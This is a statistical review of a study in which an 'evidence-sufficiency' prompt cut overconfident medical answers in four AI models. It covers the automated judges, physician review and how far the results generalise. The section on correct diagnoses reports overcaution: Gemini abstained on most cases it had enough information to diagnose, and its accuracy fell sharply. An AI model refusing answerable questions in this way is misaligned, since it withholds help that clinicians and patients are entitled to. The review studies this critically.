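### The judge, the outcome and a discarded analysis

The four models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, all with extended reasoning switched on. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, graded all 2,400 answers against a rubric. The main outcome was unsafe overconfidence, which the protocol defines as giving a definitive diagnosis, treatment recommendation or management plan when information is insufficient or contradictory, without stating uncertainty or asking for what is missing.

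In the interim analysis that Afrasyab discarded, the two prompts had mostly run on different items, which could have distorted the comparison considerably. In his later results, with the same standard prompt, the judge flagged 34% of answers to the uncertain HealthBench conversations and 66% of answers to the reworded items. To limit the cost, he used only 300 of the 1,340 original and altered questions in the final analysis.

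He describes the outcome as pre-specified, and the supplement includes a protocol. But the protocol describes the final 300-item panel and the control prompts, so he appears to have edited at least part of it after the plans changed. The study's reporting checklist marks trial registration as not applicable, which is normal for a test of software. Without a registration, readers have to rely largely on his statement about when he fixed the outcome.

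Afrasyab is the only author, and his company, Kinvectum AB, paid for the work. He declares this as a potential competing interest and states that the company has no affiliation with the developers of the models. He also states that the funder had no role in the design or analysis, which is hard to make sense of because he founded the company and did both. However, much of the evidence that weakens the headline result comes from checks that he ran and reported himself.

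### Large reductions in three models and a small one in Grok

Across all four models, flagged answers fell from 592 (49.3%) to 296 (24.7%), a reduction of 24.7 percentage points with a 95% interval of 21.8 to 27.7. The published tables give only totals, not results for each item, so readers cannot use them to check whether Afrasyab clustered this interval by item, as he promised in his protocol. The intervals for single models don't need clustering, because each model contributes only one pair per item.

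| Model | Standard prompt | Evidence-sufficiency prompt | Reduction in points (95% interval) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 (37.0 to 49.0) | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 (24.0 to 36.3) | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 (13.3 to 25.3) | 42% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 (2.0 to 10.7) | 53% |

The relative reductions are this report's calculations from the published rates. Grok had the smallest reduction in percentage points because the judge flagged few of its answers to begin with, but its relative reduction was larger than Gemini's or GPT-5.5's. Afrasyab rejected the hypothesis that the effect was the same for all four models (p < 0.001) and recommends reporting it separately for each model.

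The results also vary with what was missing from the question.

| Type of item | Pairs | Standard prompt | Evidence-sufficiency prompt | Reduction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context removed (Real-POCQi) | 572 | 46.5% | 14.9% | 31.6 (27.4 to 35.7) |
| Test results withheld (MedR-Bench) | 176 | 54.5% | 26.7% | 27.8 (19.9 to 36.4) |
| Uncertain from the start (HealthBench) | 204 | 34.3% | 15.2% | 19.1 (13.2 to 25.5) |
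| Reworded only | 84 | 65.5% | 46.4% | 19.0 (6.0 to 32.1) |
| Complete cases (MedR-Bench) | 164 | 64.0% | 57.3% | 6.7 (−1.8 to 15.2) |

In the bottom row, the reduction on complete cases was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.16 after correction for multiple tests). This seems reassuring at first, because a prompt about missing evidence should change little when no evidence is missing.

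The rates are hard to reconcile with the definition, which counts an answer as unsafely overconfident only if the information is insufficient or contradictory. The complete cases contain everything in the published case summary, yet the judge flagged 64% of the answers to them, a higher rate than for any of the three types of case with information missing. Some summaries may lack a detail that a careful doctor would want, but it seems more likely that the judge often flagged answers for being definite without properly checking whether the evidence supported them.

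Under the evidence-sufficiency prompt, the judge flagged 296 answers, almost a third of which (94) were answers to complete cases. Without the complete and reworded items, the rate falls from 45.4% to 17.1%, a reduction of 28.3 points, which is somewhat larger than the headline reduction. But the net drop in flags was also 296, and 181 of those (about 61%) came from the Real-POCQi questions with their context removed. If many of those questions were general ones with little context to lose, a large part of the headline reduction comes from models becoming more cautious about questions they could have answered.

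The judge also recorded that the models asked for missing information in 64% of answers, up from 11%, and that potentially harmful treatment recommendations fell from 13.2% to 3.3%. Afrasyab looked through a sample of the answers that had changed from unsafe to safe and found mostly requests for particular tests or history and explicit refusals to diagnose, with little vague hedging. The models identified the evidence he had removed in only 19.4% of answers, up from 8.3%. Some items had nothing removed, but even if every success came from the 748 pairs with context or test results taken out, the models would have identified the missing evidence in only about 31% of those pairs.

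### The same section labels with different instructions

The evidence-sufficiency prompt asks for labelled sections, which the standard prompt doesn't. A judge might associate these labels with careful reasoning and mark the answers as safe regardless of their content. To test this, Afrasyab kept the labels but changed the accompanying instruction, using 120 of the items and all four models, for 480 answers per prompt.

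| Section labels | Instruction | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No | Standard prompt | 46.7% |
| Yes | Neutral | 37.7% |
| Yes | Abstain if evidence is insufficient | 22.9% |
| Yes | Commit to an answer | 79.8% |

Answers with the same labels had rates from 23% to 80%, which rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the judge merely rewarded the layout. Such a reward would also have lowered the rate for answers given under an instruction to commit, but their rate was by far the highest.

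The neutral version also separates the effect of the labels from that of the instruction to abstain. Adding the labels alone lowered the rate by 9.0 points (6.2 to 11.8), and adding the instruction lowered it by a further 14.8 (11.6 to 17.8). Afrasyab bootstrapped these intervals by item. The instruction's larger effect is consistent with *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which found that explicit abstention options increased safe abstention in medical models far more than changes to the input did.

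The first 9 points could still be partly due to how the layout affected the judge. Labels might lead a model to think about the evidence before answering, or they might make an equally unsupported answer look better organised, and the judge's classifications alone aren't enough to distinguish these effects. The results also don't include a prompt that has the abstention instruction but no labels, so it's unclear how much of the effect would remain in ordinary prose.

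A more serious possibility is that the judge passes answers simply for being cautious. If it passes any answer that asks for more information, telling the models to ask for it will lower the rate on every kind of question, including those that already give enough. The control prompts would then show the same pattern. Their results are therefore good evidence that the models changed their answers, but weaker evidence that the answers improved.

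The median answer length rose from 143 to 186 words, but Afrasyab argues that longer answers don't explain the result. He points out that the prompt with the instruction to commit gave the shortest answers of any prompt with labels and the highest unsafe rate. In his table, however, the neutral version gave shorter answers, at about 128 words against 146. His conclusion still holds, and the neutral version is better evidence for it, because its answers were shorter than the standard ones and the judge flagged fewer of them.

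### Rewordings, repeated runs and contradictory findings

Two rewordings of the evidence-sufficiency prompt worked about as well as the original. On 80 items, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the rewordings produced reductions of 29.4 and 28.1 points, compared with 29.4 for the original on the same items. The check did not include Gemini or Grok.

In the repeated runs at a temperature of 0.8, individual labels often changed, but the reduction was at least 25 points in every run. The main result is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance variation in the sampled answers. Repeating the runs does not rule out mistakes that the judge makes every time.

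Afrasyab also tested cases with contradictory information. He had a model reverse one finding in each complete MedR-Bench case, for example by adding a pathology report with the opposite result. A clinician spot-checked 25 of these changes and accepted 24 as valid. The evidence-sufficiency prompt lowered the flagged rate by 50.7 points for Claude and 30.0 for GPT-5.5, but appeared to make Gemini worse. When a second judge scored the same answers, Gemini's change reversed direction and the overall reduction shrank from 19.3 points to 5.5. Afrasyab treats this part of the study as exploratory, which seems right.

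### A second judge and a smaller reduction

The second judge was Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a different developer. Its judgments of the 1,200 main pairs gave a reduction of 13.1 points, a little over half the reduction that GPT-5.4-nano's judgments gave.

The two judges agreed on 67% of the 3,534 answers that both scored. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.19. In nearly all of the disagreements, GPT-5.4-nano flagged an answer that Sonnet passed (1,147 answers, compared with 15 the other way around). The difference between the judges' unsafe rates also depended on which model had written the answers. It was about 5 percentage points for Grok and 54 for Gemini.

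A ranking of the four models by their rates of unsafe overconfidence depends heavily on the choice of judge, because the gap between judges is large for Gemini. Gemini had the highest rate in the main results, at 80.7% under the standard prompt, but most of the answers counted in such a rate would pass under the other judge.

Automated judges in other medical studies have been too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of models scored clinical safety almost a point lower, on average, than licensed clinicians did. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four automated judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 items. Afrasyab could not have predicted from either result which of his judges was closer to the truth, so he needed doctors to read his own models' answers.

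### What the doctors found

Three physicians reviewed three sets of answers. They saw only the case and the response, without the model's name, the prompt or either judge's label.

The first set had 120 answers. A majority of the doctors called 6.7% of them unsafe, while the judge, GPT-5.4-nano, had flagged 44%. The judge flagged every answer that the doctors considered unsafe, but only about 15% of its flags were correct by their standard. If the doctors' rate is close to typical of the whole test, the true reduction can't be 25 percentage points, because too few answers were unsafe to begin with.

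The second set had 90 answers and was meant to help settle disagreements between the judges. Afrasyab excluded one doctor's labels for this set. That doctor had called 87.8% of the answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% in the first set, and had given almost identical written reasons for 79 of the 90. The other two doctors marked 17 and 19 answers as truncated, while the excluded doctor marked none.

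Dropping a reviewer after seeing the labels is normally suspicious, but here there is strong evidence that the reviewer's work was careless or automated, and Afrasyab keeps the excluded sheet in the study's files. The exclusion is also very unlikely to have changed the outcome, because the remaining two doctors agreed on 97.1% of the answers they could judge, and a third reviewer can't change the majority when the other two agree. Both doctors considered the answer safe in all 46 usable cases where GPT-5.4-nano had flagged it and Sonnet had passed it.

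Truncation is a bigger problem for this set. The doctors could not judge 21 of the 90 answers, mostly because the text broke off, and a disproportionate share of these were answers that both judges had flagged. This excluded many of the answers most likely to be unsafe, so the doctors' unsafe rate is probably too low. Answers elsewhere in the study were also truncated, though less often, and the automated judges labelled them along with the rest.

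Because the first two sets contained few unsafe answers, Afrasyab assembled a third to estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly unsafe answers that it flags. He chose 72 answers from cases with missing information and from the prompt that told models to commit, without regard to the judges' labels. A sample of answers that the judge had already flagged would have made its sensitivity look perfect.

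The doctors could judge 66 of the 72 answers, and the majority called 6 unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano had flagged all 6, for a sensitivity of 100%, but with so few cases the 95% interval is 61% to 100%. Its specificity, the share of safe answers it passes, was 55% (42% to 67%), so it flagged about 27 of the 60 answers the majority considered safe.

Afrasyab concludes that the judge works as a sensitive screen with many false alarms, and that its results are trustworthy for the direction of an effect but not for absolute rates. The false alarms are well established, but the doctors' ratings support the direction less strongly than this conclusion suggests. In the third set, 8 answers were each called unsafe by at least one doctor. Seven of them came from the instruction to commit, one from the standard prompt and none from the evidence-sufficiency prompt. This is decent evidence that telling a model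 to commit is dangerous, but the study's main comparison is between the other two prompts, where the difference was one unsafe answer against none.

### Correct diagnoses that disappeared

Because the main outcome can't detect excessive abstention, Afrasyab also measured correct diagnoses on 330 pairs of answers to complete MedR-Bench cases. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% under the standard prompt to 50.3% under the evidence-sufficiency prompt, while abstentions rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

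| Model | Change in correct diagnoses | Reduction in unsafe overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −2 points | 19.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −7 points | 43.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | −10 points | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −58 points | 30.0 points |

With the prompt, Gemini's accuracy fell from 75% to 17%, and it abstained on 82% of the cases it had enough information to diagnose. The prompt did almost no such harm to GPT-5.5. Afrasyab writes that the harm was greater in models with smaller safety gains, and he calls Gemini's gain small. His main results don't support this, since Gemini had the second-largest safety gain and there was no consistent relation between gain and harm across the four models.

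The average fall of 30 points is also a poor summary because it gives extra weight to Gemini, the model with by far the worst result. The simple average of the four changes in the table is about 19 points, and the pooled fall can only be 30 if Gemini supplied between 42% and 50% of the 330 pairs.

The percentages correspond to 265 correct diagnoses, 42 abstentions and 23 other answers under the standard prompt, and 166, 153 and 11 under the evidence-sufficiency prompt. Assuming that the other answers were wrong, the evidence-sufficiency prompt led to 12 fewer wrong diagnoses and 99 fewer correct ones. If a correct diagnosis earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the prompt is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis loses more than about 8 points. This result is for complete cases, where abstaining is least useful. The prompt might prevent many more errors on cases that are missing important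 information.

Gemini abstained on most of the complete cases under the evidence-sufficiency prompt, yet GPT-5.4-nano flagged half of Gemini's answers in the main test as unsafely overconfident. False alarms are the most likely explanation, given the 54-point gap between the judges. Truncation could also contribute, if one judge counted an answer that broke off before its conclusion as an abstention and the other counted it as an unsupported plan. Counting truncated answers by model would show whether this happened.

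A single automated judge decided which diagnoses were correct, and no doctor has checked its labels, so Afrasyab calls the figures for each model provisional. These labels may be more reliable than the safety labels, because matching a diagnosis to the one in a published report is easier than deciding whether advice was justified. Still, a person should check a loss as large as Gemini's before anyone relies on it.

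### A similar experiment at Stanford

Two months earlier, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) had tested a different safety prompt on five models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. Premature closure is a medical term for settling on a conclusion before gathering enough information. The prompt instructed models to abstain when uncertain, ask for missing context, refer urgent cases and refuse unsafe requests.

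It reduced premature answers in all five models. On multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed, the rate at which models still chose an option fell from about 70% to 48%. On 861 HealthBench questions, the reductions were 4.2 to 7.9 points, compared with the 19.9 points Afrasyab found on his HealthBench items. The two studies used different models, prompts, judges and selections of questions, and Handler and colleagues included questions with enough context to answer directly, where there was little to reduce. Their results support the direction of Afrasyab's finding, but they are not evidence that a reduction of 20 or 25 points would occur elsewhere.

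The results also suggest that models can be more cautious without losing many correct answers. Four of the five models lost an average of only 1 point of accuracy on multiple-choice questions that still had a correct option. Grok 3 had the largest reductions in wrong picks but also a clear loss of accuracy. On HealthBench questions with enough context, the models asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere in 3.5% of answers on average, with or without the safety prompt.

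Handler and colleagues also used automated judges for the open-ended answers, which they list as a limitation. The multiple-choice results don't depend on a judge's opinion of tone or evidence, because picking any option is an error when none is correct. They are therefore the strongest evidence in either study that a prompt can reduce unsupported answers, although answering exam questions is quite different from advising a doctor about a patient.

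## Whether a reduction in a few models speaks for others

A hospital that reads the clinical study may not use any of the four models tested, and developers may have replaced them all by the time the hospital buys a system. Afrasyab warns that his conclusions apply only to the models he named and the period in which he ran them. The meaning of the pooled reduction of 24.7 percentage points for that hospital depends on whether the four models are the study's whole subject or represent a wider population of models.

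### Four models or a sample of four

If the conclusion is only about these four models, the uncertainty comes only from the choice of questions and from variation in the models' answers. The interval then extends about 3 points either side of 24.7. If the four represent other models as well, the interval should also include variation between models, because a different four could have given a different average. Statisticians call the models a fixed effect in the first case and a random effect in the second.

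The fixed-effect fallacy is the mistake of treating a sample as if it were the whole population. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces the name to the psychologist Herbert Clark, who used a thought experiment in 1973. Two experimenters each pick some nouns and verbs at random, test people on them, and reach opposite conclusions, both statistically significant. Each result holds only for the words that experimenter picked. Testing more people would make both results more significant without resolving the contradiction.

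For a paired comparison, the two positions differ by one term. Let D be the paired difference for model m on question i:

$$D_{im} = \beta + b_m + e_{im}$$

Here β is the average reduction, b is the amount by which a model's own reduction differs from that average, and e is everything else. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, uses a similar model to measure how much the effects of task design vary between models. If τ² is the variance of b across the population, σ² the variance of e, M the number of models and N the number of questions, then

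$$\text{Var}(\text{average reduction}) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{MN}$$

With a fixed panel, the τ² term drops out.

The published reductions are 43.0, 30.0, 19.3 and 6.3 points, but the calculation that follows is new. The standard deviation of the four figures is 15.6 points, so the standard error of their average is 15.6/√4, or 7.8 points. Because four models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small, and Student's t distribution gives 3.18 instead. The half-width is therefore about 25 points, and the interval for the average runs from roughly 0 to 50 points.

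Differences between models account for more than 95% of that variance. Asking ten times as many questions would reduce the half-width only from 24.8 to 24.4 points, while testing 20 models with the same spread would reduce it to about 7 points. A bootstrap that redraws the four models gives an interval of 12 to 37 points, which is too narrow because four models are too few to resample.

The half-width is 3 points for the average reduction in these four models on similar questions, and 25 points for the average in a population of models from which the four are assumed to be a random sample. The reduction in the hospital's own model is harder to predict. Under the same assumptions, a 95% range for the reduction in one new model runs from about −31 to 80 points. All four models improved, but this doesn't establish that others would. If the prompt were as likely to harm a randomly chosen model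 as to help it, four models would still all move in the same direction one time in eight.

The wide interval is questionable because nobody drew these models at random. Researchers usually pick well-known products from large companies, and no list exists from which they could draw a random sample. The population is also unclear. It could be every model on sale, every model weighted by its number of users, or the models that hospitals will buy next year. A calculation can't settle which one is right, so the range of 0 to 50 is more useful as a warning than as an estimate. It is safest to report each model's result separately, as Afrasyab recommends, and to apply the pooled interval only to the models tested.

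Some studies include a random effect for models but omit variation in how models respond, which is the part that matters for an intervention. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reanalysed six models as a sample from a broader population and found that its main result held. The analysis gave each model its own overall error rate but assumed that the experimental condition had the same effect on all of them, which is equivalent to setting every b to zero. The resulting interval therefore accounts for differences in models' overall error rates but not in their responses to the change.

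### Different effects or different starting points

A model-by-intervention interaction means that the effect of the intervention depends on the model. A simple test measures how far each model's reduction lies from a precision-weighted average, divides by that model's standard error, squares the result and adds up the squares. If the true reductions were all equal, the total for four models would average 3 and would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. For the clinical study it is about 103, so chance can't explain the spread. (This new calculation treats the four models' results as independent.)

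Afrasyab's own test, which gave a statistic of 52.2, compares the models' odds, the number of flagged answers divided by the number of unflagged ones. Odds are a third scale, alongside percentage points and relative reductions. The intervals and the last column below are new calculations from the published counts.

| Model | Reduction in points | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Odds divided by |
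|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 | 74% (66 to 80) | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 | 37% (30 to 44) | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | 42% (30 to 51) | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 | 53% (20 to 72) | 2.3 |

In percentage points, the prompt helped GPT-5.5 three times as much as Grok. In odds, it helped them equally.

Grok shows a floor effect. The judge flagged only 36 of its 300 answers (12.0%) under the standard prompt, so no intervention could have reduced its rate by more than 12 percentage points. The Wilson interval for this starting rate is 9% to 16%, and the next lowest rate among the four models is 46%, which is evidence that the low rate is a real property of Grok. Afrasyab infers this instead from the statistical significance of Grok's reduction, but that test concerns the change and not the starting rate.

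Differences in starting error rates can create an interaction by themselves. If a prompt prevented 40% of errors in every model, a model with an 80% error rate would improve by 32 points and one with a 10% rate by 4. The relative reductions of Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Grok are all compatible with a common value of about 39%, and only Claude's is clearly different. Setting Claude aside after seeing the results is a weak basis for a general rule, and Grok's interval is so wide that it is compatible with almost any value. Still, much of the spread in percentage points seems to come from the models' different starting error rates.

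A floor effect also makes the pooled figure depend on which models are in the panel. Replacing Claude with a second model like Grok would lower the average reduction from 24.7 to 15.5 points, even though the prompt's effect on the other three models would be unchanged. Anyone applying the result to another model therefore needs both original rates. The relative reduction may carry over better to a model with a different error rate.

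### When there are many comparisons

Testing several models also creates more chances for a false positive. Four models can be compared in six pairs, and six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Without correction, the rate of false claims was 19%, which is lower than 26% because pairs that share a model tend to give similar results.

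The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In the simulation, it lowered the false-positive rate to 4%. Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold at each step, as in this invented example with four tests.

| p-value | Holm's threshold | Holm's result | Bonferroni's result (threshold 0.0125) |
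|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | significant | significant |
| 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | significant | not significant |
| 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | not significant, so stop | not significant |
| 0.040 | none, because the procedure has stopped | not significant | not significant |

Without correction, all four would count as significant. The thresholds can safely rise because each real effect that passes leaves fewer tests that could produce a false positive. When the procedure reaches the first comparison with no real effect, the threshold is at most 0.05 divided by the number of such comparisons. The chance that any of their p-values falls below that threshold is therefore at most 5%.

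The choice of correction affects one of the clinical results. Afrasyab applied Holm's correction to 13 tests, covering the overall result, four models, three datasets and five types of question. Grok's p-value was 0.007. Bonferroni's correction would multiply it by 13, giving 0.09, so Grok's reduction would not be significant. Holm's correction multiplies it by only 2 or 3, because nearly all the other p-values are smaller, so the reduction remains significant.

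Mandujano Reyes also analysed real data from six small open models that had answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. He writes the score of model m on question i as

$$s_{im} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_i + \gamma_{im}$$

where μ is the overall average, α the model's advantage or disadvantage, δ the effect of the question and γ the remaining noise. The questions are random and the models fixed, so the conclusions concern these six models on similar questions. With two models, testing whether the α's differ is equivalent to the ordinary paired test.

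A single overall test of whether the six models differed at all gave a p-value of 0.0005. The same test gave 0.013 when it ignored which scores came from the same question. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni's or Holm's correction.

He then fitted a version of the model that also groups the questions by subject. Two of the three differences remained significant, and the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above a cutoff of 0.0033. He presents this as an example of how a borderline ranking can depend on which of two sound methods a researcher chooses. But 0.0033 is Bonferroni's cutoff, 0.05/15. Under Holm's correction, the third-smallest p-value only has to be below 0.05/13, or 0.0038, so all three differences would remain significant.

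His first attempt at that statistical model included an effect for each subject but none for each question. Its standard error for the difference between two language models was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired figure. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, so sharing subjects alone doesn't give the benefit of pairing. The study measures accuracy, but the same methods would work for overconfident errors, with the paired reduction in place of the score. Correcting for multiple comparisons limits false claims about the tested models but doesn't show that a result holds for others.

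### A panel and limits chosen beforehand

In *When Derived Measurements Mislead*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe their three models as a fixed panel, not a random sample. They studied whether a language model treats an uncertain measurement as a fact, using a heart-rhythm label that software had derived from an optical pulse sensor like those in smartwatches. In some cases the label was "regular", but an electrocardiogram (ECG) that the model never saw showed an irregular rhythm. In others the label was right, but an alarming medical history led the model to reject it.

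The researchers collected the cases each model got wrong, then gave the model a reliability score for the label and asked again. They compared scores from two programs, one of which was trained on ECG recordings. Selecting cases the model had failed would normally exaggerate an improvement, but the researchers tested both scores on the same failures, so the selection favored neither.

They also gave the models another patient's score as a control. A model that becomes more cautious whenever it sees a reliability score would react in much the same way to either patient's score, so the difference in corrected errors between the right patient's score and the wrong one shows whether the model used the information. The table shows how much the ECG-trained program improved two of the outcomes, in percentage points. The last column is a new calculation that treats the three models as a random sample.

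| Outcome | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | Average, fixed panel | Interval, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly trusted labels: errors corrected | 5.2 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 (3.3 to 8.7) | 3.8 to 8.8 |
| Wrongly rejected labels: right score minus wrong score | 6.8 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 7.5 (4.1 to 11.1) | −1 to 16 |

Whether the three models are treated as fixed or as a random sample makes almost no difference to the interval for wrongly trusted labels (the overconfident errors), because the three gains are so similar. For wrongly rejected labels, this choice determines whether the interval excludes zero. The random-sample intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they leave out the sampling error that all three models share from being tested on the same patients.

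Guo and colleagues set a limit on harm before the analysis. The confidence interval for the ECG-trained score's increase in unnecessary requests for verification had to stay entirely below 2 points. All three models passed, including DeepSeek, whose increase of 1.3 points (interval 0.2 to 1.85) is evidence of a small real increase. The researchers describe the limit as an engineering choice with no clinical validation.

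They also tested Qwen3-8B with three wordings of the prompt that contained the same facts. One was the original template, another told the case as a clinical narrative, and a third separated the reliability of the measurement from the patient's condition. The model trusted every misleading label with the original wording and 88% of them with the third. For these labels, the ECG-trained program still had an advantage of between 4.9 and 7.6 points on the right-score-minus-wrong-score measure under all three wordings. No other model received all three, so the study can't show whether the best wording for one model is also the best for another. The final test on new patients also used only Qwen3-8B, so it extends the result to more patients but not to more models.

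The supplement lists what each result supports and what readers should not conclude from it. According to this list, the three-model comparison supports the claim that the positive effects persist in the models tested, but not that they are universal.

### Models that share their mistakes

The evidence-sufficiency prompt reduced flagged answers in all four models it was tested on, and the Stanford prompt reduced premature answers in all five of the models it was tested on. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so these results amount to fewer than nine independent confirmations.

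In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, each with four options. For each Claude model, he counted how often it and GPT-4.1 chose the same option on questions they both got wrong.

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
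| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

Models favour some positions in the list of options over others, so Ding calculated the chance rate of agreement from the wrong letters that each model tended to choose, rather than assuming a rate of one third because there are three wrong options. Two of the three tests remain significant after Holm's correction.

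These errors were mostly confident, in the sense that the models repeated them. On average, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to these questions in about 85% of attempts, and the Claude models did so in about 78%. Ding calls the comparison exploratory, and about a dozen shared errors per pair is very little data. All four models also missed the same six questions, and the answer key may be wrong on at least one of them, which would make a correct answer look like a shared error.

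Larger comparisons have also found that models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, more often if they come from the same developer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Agreement among wrong answers doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines both in one measure.

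Several studies convert such correlations into an effective number of independent models. With n models and an average correlation ρ between their errors, *SynthAVE* (2026) uses

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

It applied this to 21 automated judges of product data. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges are worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so a model from another developer adds more than one from the same family, but less than an independent one would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine judges.

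*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models provide the equivalent of about 1.6 independent evaluations, but this probably overstates how much bias the models share. The paper bases the estimate on the correlation between the models' answers instead of their errors. Even models with independent errors would often agree, because some packages involve cryptography and others don't.

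Models that make the same errors don't necessarily improve on the same items. In the clinical study, the published interval for the 120-item subset suggests that different models tended to improve on different items. But if developers use similar data and training methods, their models may respond to a prompt more similarly than models from a wider population would. The spread among four such models would then understate how much models differ in general. The half-width of 25 points is for a random sample of models. If the four models' reductions had the correlation of 0.34 that *SynthAVE* found between families, the half-width would have to be about 1.75 times as large. That correlation is between judges' errors, however, and none of these studies measured the correlation between reductions.

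## Whether a reduction survives a change of wording

A reduction that appears in every model tested may still depend on the exact wording of the test. Researchers usually write only one version of each question, of the instruction against overconfidence, and of the request for a confidence rating.

Rewording the question shows whether the reduction holds when users phrase the same request differently. Rewording the instruction shows whether the effect comes from the instruction's meaning or from one phrasing that happened to work. Rewording the request for a confidence rating tests the measurement rather than the intervention, since a model's stated confidence can change while its answers stay the same.

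### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

*Brittlebench* treats a change to a question as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the model still has all the information it needs. The researchers had a language model check 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark. For the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also labelled 35 examples each. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of cases.

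Paraphrases in a test of overconfidence need a stricter check, because some of the questions omit information on purpose. For example, a paraphrase of the Prednisone question that mentions a "little terrier" hints at the dog's weight, which the original leaves out. The model should still ask for the weight, but a guess would be more defensible than it was with the original wording.

There is no answer key for checking whether two wordings of an instruction mean the same thing. "Say if anything is missing" and "Don't answer if anything is missing" both discourage overconfidence, but only the second rules out a provisional answer. If the second produces a larger reduction in overconfident errors, the difference in meaning may be the cause.

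Researchers can check whether two versions are paraphrases by showing both to people who haven't seen any results and asking them to list the information in each question or the requirements in each instruction. If the lists differ, the versions aren't paraphrases. The check has to happen before the run, because dropping paraphrases that weakened the result would make it look more consistent across wordings than it is.

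### How far wording moves a single score

Most of the evidence for treating wording as a main source of uncertainty comes from accuracy scores. *Brittlebench* applied four kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest fall in accuracy within each kind. Typos and other changes to individual words lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Adding stray characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 21.6 points. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

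Ordinary paraphrases lowered scores much less, by 0.4 points for Claude and between 0 and 1.2 for the six open models, although GPT-5, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier for models to answer. The share of variance that *Brittlebench* attributes to wording, up to half for some models, includes the effects of typos and stray punctuation. That share is also an upper limit, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from prediction noise.

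Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found larger effects in small open models. They tested ten models with 1 to 8 billion weights on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy across four prompts. On SST-2, a set of sentences to label as positive or negative, the gap was 8 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 for Mistral-7B. Mistral's gap on MMLU-Pro was only 1.4 points, so a model's accuracy may vary greatly with the prompt on one task and very little on another.

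Some of this comes from differences in content, because the four prompts aren't strict paraphrases. One adds three worked examples, and another leaves out the explicit instruction. A user could encounter either kind of prompt in practice, but the gap between them doesn't show the effect of wording alone.

A fifth prompt shows how a scoring rule can make a change of wording appear to lower accuracy. It asked the models to reason step by step before choosing an answer to school science questions. The scorer normally read the first character of the reply as the answer, but replies now often began with a word such as "Let" or "First". Average accuracy across five models fell from 79.6% to 14.2%. When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for the final answer, accuracy rose to 75.5%.

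An instruction against overconfidence can easily cause the same problem, for example by telling the model to discuss missing information before it answers. The scorer would then fail to read some answers, but only in the intervention condition. This would hide a real reduction if the scorer counts unreadable answers as errors, or create a false one if it counts them as abstentions.

### Different confidence in the same answer

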